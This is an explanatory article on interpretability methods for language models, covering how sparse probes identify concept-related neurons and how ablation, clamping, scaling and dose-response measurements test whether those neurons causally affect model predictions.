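# Testing whether neurons found by sparse probes matter: ablation and activation setting

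## What a probe shows and what an intervention adds

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Much of its computation happens in neurons, small units that each output one number per token. Some neurons' outputs correspond to concepts a person would recognise. For example, a neuron may output high values on French text and values near zero on everything else. To find such neurons, researchers train a sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the outputs of a few neurons. If the probe succeeds, those neurons carry information about the concept, but the model may not rely on them. To test whether it does, researchers change the neurons' outputs and measure how the model's predictions change.

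### Neurons and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream (many papers call it the hidden state), and passes it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. The model uses the final sum to compute a probability for each possible next token.

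Inside an MLP layer, neuron number i takes a weighted sum of the stream and puts it through a nonlinear function:

aᵢ = σ(uᵢ · γ(h) + cᵢ)

Here h is the stream vector, γ a normalisation, uᵢ the neuron's input weights and cᵢ a constant. The function σ lets large positive sums through almost unchanged and presses large negative ones close to zero. The result, aᵢ, is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed vector of output weights, wᵢ, as long as the stream itself, and the layer adds these vectors to the stream in proportion to the activations:

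h_new = h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and b a constant vector. A neuron at 0 adds nothing; a neuron at 3 adds three times its output vector. Later layers receive only the sum. A researcher can record aᵢ directly, which no later layer can do, and much of the trouble with probes comes from that difference.

Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use it for a single dimension of any component's output, including the coordinates of the residual stream. Below, it means one unit of an MLP layer after the nonlinearity σ, except where a study works with other units. One reason to prefer this narrower sense is that σ acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own than a single coordinate of the residual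 stream.

### How a sparse probe works

To build a probe, a researcher runs the model over text with labelled tokens (French or not French, say), records a layer's activations at those tokens, and fits a linear classifier to predict the label from them. A k-sparse probe can give weight to at most k neurons, whereas an ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer. With k = 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on one neuron.

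Choosing the k neurons is the hard part, because the number of possible subsets is enormous and no known efficient method is sure to find the best one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small k, they then ran an exact optimisation algorithm on this shortlist. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest coefficients until k were left. In both cases, they then fitted a new logistic regression to the selected neurons. They did this for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (roughly 12,000 to 524,000 neurons). For concepts that belong to a whole passage, such as its language, they averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. These averages don't distinguish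 a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns.

They scored each probe on text it had not seen, using F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's positive calls that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the probe catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens are French, and a neuron exceeds its threshold on 120 tokens, 90 of them French. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is about 0.82. Accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts because a classifier that labels every token "not French" would be right on 90 percent of these tokens but have an F1 of zero.

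Precision and recall are also informative separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the largest model that fired on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles.

A concept is decodable from a set of neurons if a probe can predict the concept from their activations, and a neuron is decodable if such a probe selects it.

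### Prediction without use

Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing "offers limited insight into causation" and is highly sensitive to spurious correlations in the probing dataset. A neuron can score well on a probe without affecting how the model uses the concept.

Later layers may not respond to a neuron that a probe finds. The neuron adds aᵢwᵢ to the residual stream, and this matters only if later weights respond to the direction wᵢ. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a similar case with whole activation vectors. A probe read the activations at the end of a prompt and predicted which animal the model would name. In Llama-3 8B, it reached an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. The experimenters then replaced the activations at the prompt's last token, at all layers, with those from the last token of a second prompt, and let the model continue. If the decoded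 information had determined the choice of animal, the model should have named the second prompt's animal. It did so less than 10 percent of the time, and its output changed at all less than 30 percent of the time. The swap replaced everything at that position, so the model was presumably getting the animal from earlier tokens.

A neuron found by a probe may only correlate with the neuron the model uses. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, chooses between "greet" and "greets" in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They found ten units from which a classifier could decode the subject's number well when the subject appeared. After a second noun, as in "the boys near the car", these units switched to the number of that noun. Two other units kept the subject's number until the verb. Fixing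 one of these two at zero cut accuracy on sentences with a plural subject followed by a singular noun from 92 percent to 48, about what guessing would give. The ten units do help in short sentences, but a probe trained only at the subject would rank them highly and so be misleading about agreement over a distance.

The third problem is that a probe's score depends on the negative examples in its dataset. If a researcher probes for politicians and uses random tokens as negatives, a neuron that responds to people in general will score well, because few random tokens name a person. Gurnee and colleagues encountered this problem when probing for titles of academic papers. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations over a larger text sample. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the random negatives to noticeably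 lower the score.

### From encoded to used information

Probing was at its height between 2016 and 2019, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers trained probes on layer after layer to see whether they could recover properties such as a word's grammatical category or the length of the sentence, and built up a large catalogue of the properties they found. They tended to assume that a network would encode the information it needed.

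Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested the assumption by training sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from one encoder with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent when the same encoder was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a comparison on the full training data, accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent when the word vectors were randomly initialised instead, which is still above chance.

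That experiment showed that a model can encode a property without using it, but it didn't show how to find out which encoded properties a given model does use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from the representation and checking whether the model got worse. They worked with BERT, a transformer that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label, then passed the altered representations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 percent of the words correctly, an easy task because the words were visible in the input.

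| Property | Commonest label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct after removal (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
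| End of phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily finds phrase boundaries in BERT's representations, but BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, though they tested only six properties, too few to show much either way. They also point out that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the final layer.

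The large drops deserve more suspicion. The procedure removed 738 directions from a vector of 768 numbers to erase syntactic dependency, so little information of any kind can have survived. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties and found that random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of them. The paper then tested two methods that remove only one direction per label, which meant 41 for dependency. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, while targeted removal lowered word accuracy to between 65 and 87 percent with one method and between 71 and 90 percent with the other. BERT does use these properties, but the first estimates of how much were far too high.

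Amnesic probing deletes directions that are spread across all the units of a representation, so it cannot identify which neurons matter. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied individual units, which were dimensions of the hidden state, and found that the units best for probing overlap only partly with those that change the output when altered.

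*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, but tests the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions. The paper breaks down a probe that distinguishes true from false statements into these features. Deleting features that had large weights in the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped the answer in 6 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent for the same number of random features. A large weight in the probe was therefore only a weak sign that a feature affected the answer. Deleting features that ranked high on both weight and sensitivity flipped the answer in up to 27 percent of cases. That figure is less surprising because a measure of sensitivity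 had helped to select the features, and on held-out data the gap narrowed to 12 percent against 8.5 percent.

### Changing an activation

To intervene on a neuron, a researcher runs the model up to the neuron's layer, replaces the activation aᵢ with a chosen value ãᵢ, and then runs the remaining layers. By the formula for the layer's output, this changes the stream at that token by exactly (ãᵢ − aᵢ)wᵢ. The input and all the other neurons in the layer stay the same, so any difference in the prediction must come from this change. Observing activations on recorded text cannot isolate a neuron's effect in this way, because a French neuron's activation rises together with everything else that distinguishes French from English.

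A changed prediction is weak evidence by itself, because a large enough disturbance to almost any part of a model will disrupt some of its predictions. Antverg and Belinkov therefore look for a change confined to the property in question. For example, an intervention on tense should turn "sleeps" into "slept", not into an unrelated word. A neuron counts as causally important when changing it alters the model's behaviour on the concept more than the same change to comparable neurons does.

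Calling a neuron "important" can mean several different things, and each claim needs its own test. One claim is that the neuron is necessary, meaning that the behaviour suffers without it. Ablation tests this by replacing the neuron's activation with zero, or with an average, on inputs where the concept is present. A neuron is necessary only relative to some set of inputs. For example, the unit that Lakretz and colleagues found for plural subjects is necessary when a singular noun comes between subject and verb, but removing it lowers accuracy by less than ten points in "the boys greet the guy". An ablation that doesn't hurt the behaviour shows only that the model can do without the neuron. The model may still use the neuron whenever it is available.

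A neuron is sufficient for a behaviour if switching it on produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. Ablation can't test this because it only removes signal. Researchers can test it by clamping the neuron (fixing it at a high value) on inputs that lack the concept. For example, they could clamp a French neuron on English text and check whether the model begins to predict French words. Even if it does, the effect depends on the rest of the network, which has to turn the added vector into French.

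The weakest claim is that a neuron is influential, meaning that the behaviour shifts gradually as the neuron's activation changes. For example, raising the activation of a French neuron might make French words somewhat more likely without ever making one the top prediction. Such a neuron may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour, and many neurons are probably like this when thousands add to the same residual stream. Testing for influence requires setting the activation to a range of values and measuring the output at each, because an ablation or a single clamped value shows the effect at only one.

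## Ablation: replacing a neuron's activation with zero, a mean or another value

An ablation replaces a neuron's activation with another value, and the choice of value can greatly change the result.

### The procedure

Suppose a sparse probe has picked out a neuron for French. A researcher runs the model twice on the same French text, once intact and once with the ablation. For the second run, they choose which neurons to ablate (call this set S) and at which tokens. If S contains several neurons in one layer, their effects on the residual stream add up, and the stream at each chosen token shifts by

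Δh = Σ (ãᵢ − aᵢ)wᵢ

where the sum runs over the ablated neurons in the layer. If S also includes neurons in later layers, the researcher's code overwrites them too, whatever they would have computed from the altered stream. Finally, the researcher compares the two runs, for example by the probability that each gives to the correct next word.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use notation from causal inference to describe ablation. They write p(y | x; do(S ← 0)) for the probability of token y on input x with every activation in S set to zero. They take the most probable token under this intervention as the ablated model's answer, and compare the ablated model's accuracy with the intact model's. Replacing the 0 with other values gives the other kinds of ablation.

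### The replacement values

In the table below, a(x) is the neuron's activation on input x, and ã is the value that replaces it.

| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | ã = 0 | How well does the model do if the neuron adds nothing to the stream? |
| Mean | ã = [a(x₁) + … + a(x_N)] / N, over N reference inputs | How well does it do if the neuron stays at its average and stops varying with the input? |
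| Resample | ã = a(x′), with x′ drawn at random | How well does it do if the neuron's output comes from an unrelated text? |
| Counterfactual | ã = a(x*), with x* a partner of x that differs in the concept | Does the difference between the two inputs reach the output through this neuron? |
| Peak | ã = y + ε/2, where the range from y to y + ε contains more activations than any other range of width ε | How well does it do if the neuron stays at its most common value? |
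| Optimal | ã = the v that minimises the average of L(M(x; a ← v), M(x)) | How well could it do at best with the neuron stuck at one value? |

In the last row, M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a ← v) is its prediction with the neuron's activation fixed at v, and L is a loss that increases with the difference between the two predictions.

Counterfactual ablation, which many papers call activation patching, is resample ablation with a carefully chosen donor. It needs pairs of inputs that match token for token except where the concept differs, such as "the key is" and "the keys are". Such pairs are easy to write for grammatical number but hard for French, because a translation rarely lines up with the original word by word.

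Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) introduced peak ablation in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They suggest that a neuron has a default activation, which it outputs when the input contains nothing relevant, and that its activation moves away from this default in proportion to the features it detects. Peak ablation replaces the neuron's activation with the default, which they find by sorting the neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and taking the centre of the fullest bin.

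Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the last method in the table. They want to know how well the model could have done on a task without a given component, so they argue that the replacement should do as little damage as possible while containing no information about the input. They prove that a constant achieves this. A random replacement, as in resample ablation, gives an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of those losses. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can have a lower loss than the best constant. Counterfactual ablation falls outside the proof because its replacement depends on the input and may therefore preserve information that helps with the task.

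Researchers have to search for the optimal constant because no formula gives it. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the component's mean over the task data and adjusts the value by gradient descent until the loss on held-out data stops improving, for at most 1,000 steps. The best value for one component also depends on which others researchers ablate with it, so comparing many candidate sets of neurons takes a lot of compute.

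An optimal constant, like a mean, depends on the data used to compute it. If a researcher fits the constant for a French neuron on French text alone, it will probably be close to the neuron's usual activation on French. The ablation then changes almost nothing, and the neuron looks unimportant even if the model depends on it to tell French from English. The reference data for testing a concept therefore has to include inputs without that concept.

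### Why an ablation can damage unrelated behaviour

Setting a neuron to zero sounds like switching it off, but Li and Subramani point out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Nothing in training makes it a neutral state. To see what zero ablation removes, split the activation into its average μ over some reference data and its deviation δ(x) from that average on a given input:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

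*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads, and it works equally well for neurons. Mean ablation changes the stream by −δ(x)w, where w is the neuron's output vector. Zero ablation changes it by −μw − δ(x)w. The extra term, −μw, is the same on every input, so adding it can't remove information about whether the text is French. But later layers were trained with μw in the stream, so they may work badly without it on any text, French or not.

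How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on how far a neuron's activation usually is from zero. Pochinkov and colleagues plotted the activations of attention neurons, which are coordinates of an attention head's output just before its final weight matrix. Most neurons' activations were centred on zero, but a minority were not, and one neuron's distribution had two peaks, neither of them at zero. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity brings many activations close to zero, so zero should be a reasonable replacement for most neurons there, though not necessarily for the one a probe selects.

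Li and Janson separate two ways in which replacing an activation can hurt the model. Deletion is the loss of the information that the original activation carried, which is the effect a researcher wants to measure. Spoofing occurs when the new value acts as a false signal. For example, setting a French neuron to zero on French text makes the stream look a little more like English. If other neurons still signal French, the later layers receive a combination of signals that may never have occurred in training, called an off-distribution state. These layers were not trained to handle it, so their outputs may become incoherent, and the errors can affect spelling, punctuation or anything else they compute.

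Using the mean doesn't fully solve the problem. A neuron that outputs 2.5 on French and 0 on English has a mean of 1.25 over a balanced dataset, a value it would hardly ever produce. Resampled values are realistic one at a time, but if a researcher ablates many neurons, activations from a random donor text fit badly with the rest of the current input. Even the optimal constant can spoof, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because any value of a neuron may carry information about the input to later layers.

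So a fall in performance after an ablation may come partly or even mainly from spoofing. Comparing the neuron with randomly chosen ones doesn't fully rule this out. If most random neurons rest near zero and the neuron in question rests at 3, setting all of them to zero disturbs that neuron much more.

### Measuring an ablation as a dose

The same method can be a mild intervention on one neuron and an extreme one on another. To make them comparable, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value on a common scale. Take an input and a contrasting partner that differs in the concept. Let a be the neuron's activation on the input and a′ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is D = a′ − a. Setting the neuron to a value v then gives

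dose = 2(m − v) / D

A dose of +1 (v = a) leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 (v = a′) gives the neuron its value on the opposite input. A dose of 0 sets the activation to the midpoint between the two. Doses below −1 push the activation past the opposite value, and doses above +1 exaggerate the original one. If a = a′, the neuron doesn't distinguish the two inputs and the dose is undefined.

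Two hypothetical neurons illustrate the scale. Neuron A has an activation of 2.5 on French text and 0 on English text. On French text, m = 1.25 and D = 0 − 2.5 = −2.5, so zero ablation gives 2(1.25 − 0)/(−2.5) = −1. Neuron B has an activation of 4 on one class of inputs and 3 on another. On the first class, m = 3.5 and D = 3 − 4 = −1, so zero ablation gives 2(3.5 − 0)/(−1) = −7.

| Neuron (invented) | Value written in | Dose on first class | Dose on second class |
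|---|---|---|---|
| A: 2.5 on French, 0 on English | 0 (zero ablation) | −1 | +1 |
| A | 1.25 (mean, half the data French) | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.125 (mean, 5% of the data French) | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| A | 2.5 (mean, all the data French) | +1 | −1 |
| B: 4 on first class, 3 on second | 0 (zero ablation) | −7 | +7 |
| B | 3.5 (mean, classes equally common) | 0 | 0 |

For neuron A, zero ablation on French text removes the signal for French and gives the neuron exactly the value it has on English. For neuron B, zero lies far outside the normal range. If the model fails after this ablation, the failure is weak evidence of how it uses the difference between 4 and 3, because zero is at least three times as far from either value as they are from each other.

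 Each half-step here is 0.5, counted from the midpoint of 3.5, so the value for the opposite class is only one away.

The dose from mean ablation depends on the mix of classes in the reference data. If a fraction q of the data belongs to the same class as the input, the mean is qa + (1 − q)a′, and the formula gives a dose of 2q − 1. With 5 percent French data, the dose on French text is −0.9, so for a rare concept, mean ablation is almost the same as giving the neuron the opposite value. Two researchers who both report "mean ablation" of the same neuron may therefore have used quite different doses.

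Real neurons' activations vary within each class, so the doses vary too. Ahmad and colleagues studied pairs of true and false statements, using the one or two neurons in each of four models that carry about half of the model's verdict. Replacing activations with the mean of a balanced dataset gave an average dose of 0, but the dose reached an absolute value of 5.1 on single pairs, because some pairs differ so little that even a small shift is large relative to the difference. Resampling from balanced data was about equally likely to pick a donor from either class. A donor of the same class leaves the neuron near +1, where the ablation does almost nothing, and a donor of the other class moves it to about −1. Averaging over these runs combines cases with almost no change and cases with a complete swap.

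The last column of the table shows a side effect of every constant. Exchanging the input and its partner reverses the sign of D but leaves m unchanged, so a constant always gives the two inputs opposite doses. A constant that removes signal from one class may therefore add it to the other. The balanced mean of 1.25 moves neuron A halfway towards French on every English token, and the all-French mean moves it the whole way. If English predictions then get worse, the cause is a signal that the ablation added, since the neuron was inactive on those tokens. Zero ablation avoids this for a neuron that rests at zero, because it doesn't change the tokens where the neuron is inactive. Measuring the damage separately on texts with and without the concept reveals an added signal.

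### How much the choice of value matters

In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues compared replacement values by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons, 10 percent at a time, until none were left. They used two language models (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), a model that fills in masked words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT). The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct with half of the neurons ablated. They tried up to three kinds of resampling, using activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text (random pixels for ViT). The last row gives the best resampling result.

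| Replacement | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample (best) | 29.9 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, though its lead over mean ablation was small. In OPT the lead was about two points, no more than the variation between repeated runs with different random neurons. With 90 percent of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, however, zero ablation kept 11.2 percent accuracy and peak ablation only 6.4 percent. The poor results for resampling are the clearest finding, but the replacement activations came mostly from nonsense text, which is a harsher test than resampling from ordinary prompts. The experiment also chose neurons without regard to any concept, so it compares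 the methods' side effects, not their ability to identify important neurons.

Li and Janson addressed that question more directly, also in 2024, in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They ablated each attention head and each whole MLP layer in turn on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model should predict "John". For the median component, the optimal constant raised the loss 11.1 percent as much as zero did, 17.7 percent as much as resampling did and 33.0 percent as much as the mean did. The proof above guarantees that the optimal constant raises the loss least, but it doesn't establish by how much. If the excess loss from zeroing is all spoofing, as Li and Janson argue, then almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component didn't come from lost information.

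They also checked whether the methods rank components in the same order as counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best earlier method when suitable pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.907 for the optimal constant, about 0.83 for both the mean and resampling, and 0.590 for zero. Zero ablation exaggerated the damage and changed which components looked important. However, whole layers and heads are much larger than single neurons, so zeroing one neuron should disturb the residual stream far less.

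Zero ablation looks better in later comparisons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost on grammar tests under zero and mean ablation. The losses correlated at 0.988 or above in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The simplest explanation is that the mean activations were within about 0.0001 of zero in the models with high correlations, so the two methods were nearly the same intervention. In GPT-2 the means were often well away from zero. This difference is a reason to check whether Li and Janson's figures hold for newer models.

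*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar agreement for five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 points under mean ablation, with a spread of about six points in each case.

Li and Subramani tested MLP neurons in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks that included addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they ablated the neurons that ranked among the most important on at least half of the examples, often a few thousand neurons. They then measured how much further accuracy fell than when they ablated the same number of random neurons, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. With one method of ranking neurons, the average was 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation. With another, it was 0.50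 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation, and most of that difference came from two Llama models. The choice between zero and mean ablation hardly affected the overall conclusion, although it did affect individual cases. Agreement between the two doesn't show that either is free of spoofing, since both can push a model off-distribution.

Counterfactual values give much larger effects. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ranked MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-32B by their estimated importance for each of a set of tasks. They ablated the top 0.1 percent for one task and measured the accuracy lost on other tasks of the same type, in percentage points:

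| Type of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Han and colleagues expected this, because a counterfactual value pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas a mean only removes support for the right one. On the dose scale, the counterfactual value is −1 on every input by definition. Their ranking also favours counterfactual replacement, since it orders neurons by how much that replacement is estimated to change their contribution. Zero and the mean had no consistent order. With all three methods, neurons for one type of task mattered more for that type than for the others.

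The comparisons suggest that zero and mean ablation usually lead to the same broad conclusion for MLP neurons in recent models. But the size of an effect is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value. A researcher can easily check whether a neuron is an exception by looking at its typical activations before ablating it.

### Every token or chosen tokens

What an ablation tests depends as much on which tokens it covers as on the replacement value. A French neuron is likely to be active at many tokens of a French passage. If a researcher ablates it at only one, later attention layers can still use its output at earlier tokens, and the model's predictions may barely change, as probably happened in the experiment on planned animal names. Ablating the neuron at every token prevents this, so it is a better test of whether the model can do without the neuron altogether. However, it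 also disturbs the residual stream in many more places, and any off-distribution damage accumulates.

Ablation at chosen tokens can show where the model uses a neuron. In "the boys near the car greet", for example, a researcher could ablate a neuron for grammatical number only at "boys" and, in a separate run, only at "car". If the model gets the verb wrong only in the first run, it relies on the neuron's output at the subject, which ablating at both tokens together couldn't show.

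For mean ablation, the researcher also has to choose between one mean for all positions in the prompt and a separate mean for each. Li and Subramani compute a separate mean for each position, and use the overall mean at positions beyond the longest reference input. This suits prompts built from a template, such as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", where the same position always plays the same role. In ordinary text, the tenth token could be anything, so the mean at that position has no special significance.

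When a model generates text, the code has to repeat the ablation at each new token, or it will apply only to the prompt. Han and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-32B, asking it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from a fresh one. To make the effect visible in a single answer, they set the top 5 percent of neurons for a type of task to zero, a much larger group than in their main experiment. Without its language neurons, the model still got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they ablated its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but drew wrong conclusions, such as that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is only one question, but general damage would not easily explain the contrast, because it should have harmed both grammar and physics in each run.

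## Setting neurons to high or target values

To test whether a neuron is sufficient for a behaviour, a researcher has to raise its activation on inputs that lack the concept. There are several ways to do this, and the choice affects what they can conclude.

### Four ways to change an activation

In the formulas below, a is the activation the model computes, ã is the value that replaces it, and w is the neuron's output vector. The function μ(z) gives the neuron's average activation on inputs of class z, such as English, and z′ is the class the researcher wants to imitate.

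| Method | Replacement | Change to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | ã = c | (c − a)w |
| Adding an offset | ã = a + b | bw |
| Scaling | ã = s × a | (s − 1)aw |
| Class-mean shift | ã = a + α[μ(z′) − μ(z)] | α[μ(z′) − μ(z)]w |

Unlike clamping, an offset keeps the neuron's own variation and adds the same vector to the residual stream at every position. A class-mean shift is an offset whose size comes from data. With α = 1, it moves the neuron's activation on a typical English token to the French average, and a larger α moves it past that average. Zero ablation is a special case of both clamping (c = 0) and scaling (s = 0).

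Suppose a French neuron has an average activation of 2.5 on French and 0.1 on English. The next table gives its new activation at three tokens.

| Intervention | English token at 0 | English token at 0.4 | French token at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Offset of 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Scale by 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Scale by 100 | 0 | 40 | 250 |
| Shift from English to French, α = 1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | – |

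Scaling a neuron's activation can't switch on a silent neuron, because any factor times zero is zero. It therefore can't test whether the neuron is sufficient for a behaviour on inputs that lack the concept. Even a factor of 100 leaves a token's activation of 0 unchanged, while it raises an activation of 0.4, where the neuron was responding weakly to something else, to 40, far above anything the neuron outputs on French.

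Negative activations cause another problem. Some common nonlinear functions output small negative numbers for some inputs. Scaling an activation of −0.1 by 10 gives −1, which moves the stream away from French. In many recent models, including the Llama family, the activation is the product of a nonlinear function and a second weighted sum, so it can be strongly negative, and the "high" value for such a neuron may be well below zero.

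Scaling does have the advantage of adding no signal at tokens where the neuron is inactive. This makes it suitable for testing whether strengthening an existing signal increases its effect, and researchers have used it this way on neurons associated with hallucination.

### Choosing the value

Some neurons rarely exceed 1 and others often reach 20, so researchers usually choose the value from the neuron's own recorded activations.

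Researchers can set a neuron to its average activation on inputs of the target class, to a high percentile of its activations, or to a fraction or multiple of its maximum. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, raised neurons to the 99th percentile of their values on sentences about a personality trait. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the maximum with features of a sparse autoencoder, adding a proportion of each feature's highest recorded activation.

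These choices give very different doses. For example, if the French neuron is inactive on an English token and has an activation of 2.5 on the token's French partner, setting it to v on the English token gives a dose of 1 − 0.8v. The values below are invented, but large gaps between the average and the maximum are common.

| Value | Activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Average on French text | 2.5 | −1 |
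| 99th percentile on French text | 6 | −3.8 |
| Maximum | 11 | −7.8 |
| Twice the maximum | 22 | −16.6 |

The maximum activation is the least reliable guide, because it depends on a single token and tends to rise with the amount of text recorded. Percentiles are steadier, but they depend on the mix of text. If 5 percent of a corpus is French, the neuron's 99th percentile over the whole corpus may be an ordinary value for French text. The neuron exceeds its 99th percentile over French text alone at only one French token in a hundred.

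Setting thousands of neurons to their 99th percentiles at once probably creates a combination that no text would produce, even if each neuron sometimes reaches that value. One remedy is activation patching, which copies all the values from one real input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt. The copied values occurred together in the source input, but they may not fit the rest of the input they are copied into, as in resample ablation.

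### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the model's output against a range of values for the neuron. For small changes, calculus predicts a straight line:

f(a + Δ) ≈ f(a) + gΔ

Here f is the output (such as the probability of a French word), Δ is the change in activation, and g is the slope. With larger changes, the curve flattens (saturation), and eventually the model's output becomes incoherent (breakdown).

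Normalisation helps to explain both. Before a later layer reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. Suppose the stream vector h is ten times as long as the neuron's output vector w and at right angles to it. After an increase of Δ in the neuron's activation, the rescaled vector retains this fraction of the original h:

10 / √(100 + Δ²)

The fraction is 97 percent for Δ = 2.5, 71 percent for Δ = 10, and 10 percent for Δ = 100. At Δ = 100, the rescaled vector points almost entirely along w, and little remains of everything else in the stream, such as information about the subject of the sentence. Raising the neuron's activation further changes little, so its effect saturates. A probability also saturates because it can't exceed 1.

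Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured how far the linear relationship extends. They asked seven models factual questions that they answered correctly, such as the name of Japan's capital. They shifted the activations of randomly chosen MLP neurons by −10 to +10, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer. They defined the neuron empirical gradient as the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin.

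A neuron counted as linear on a prompt if the shift and the change in probability had an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts within ±2. By this standard, 92 to 97 percent of neurons were linear in two BERT and four Llama models, but only 65 percent were in Qwen2.5-7B. About half the neurons made the right answer more likely when shifted upwards, and the rest made it less likely.

The fit worsened with larger shifts and with more neurons. But when Zhao and colleagues shifted 4,096 neurons at once by up to 0.5, the changes predicted from the slopes still had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual changes in both models they tried.

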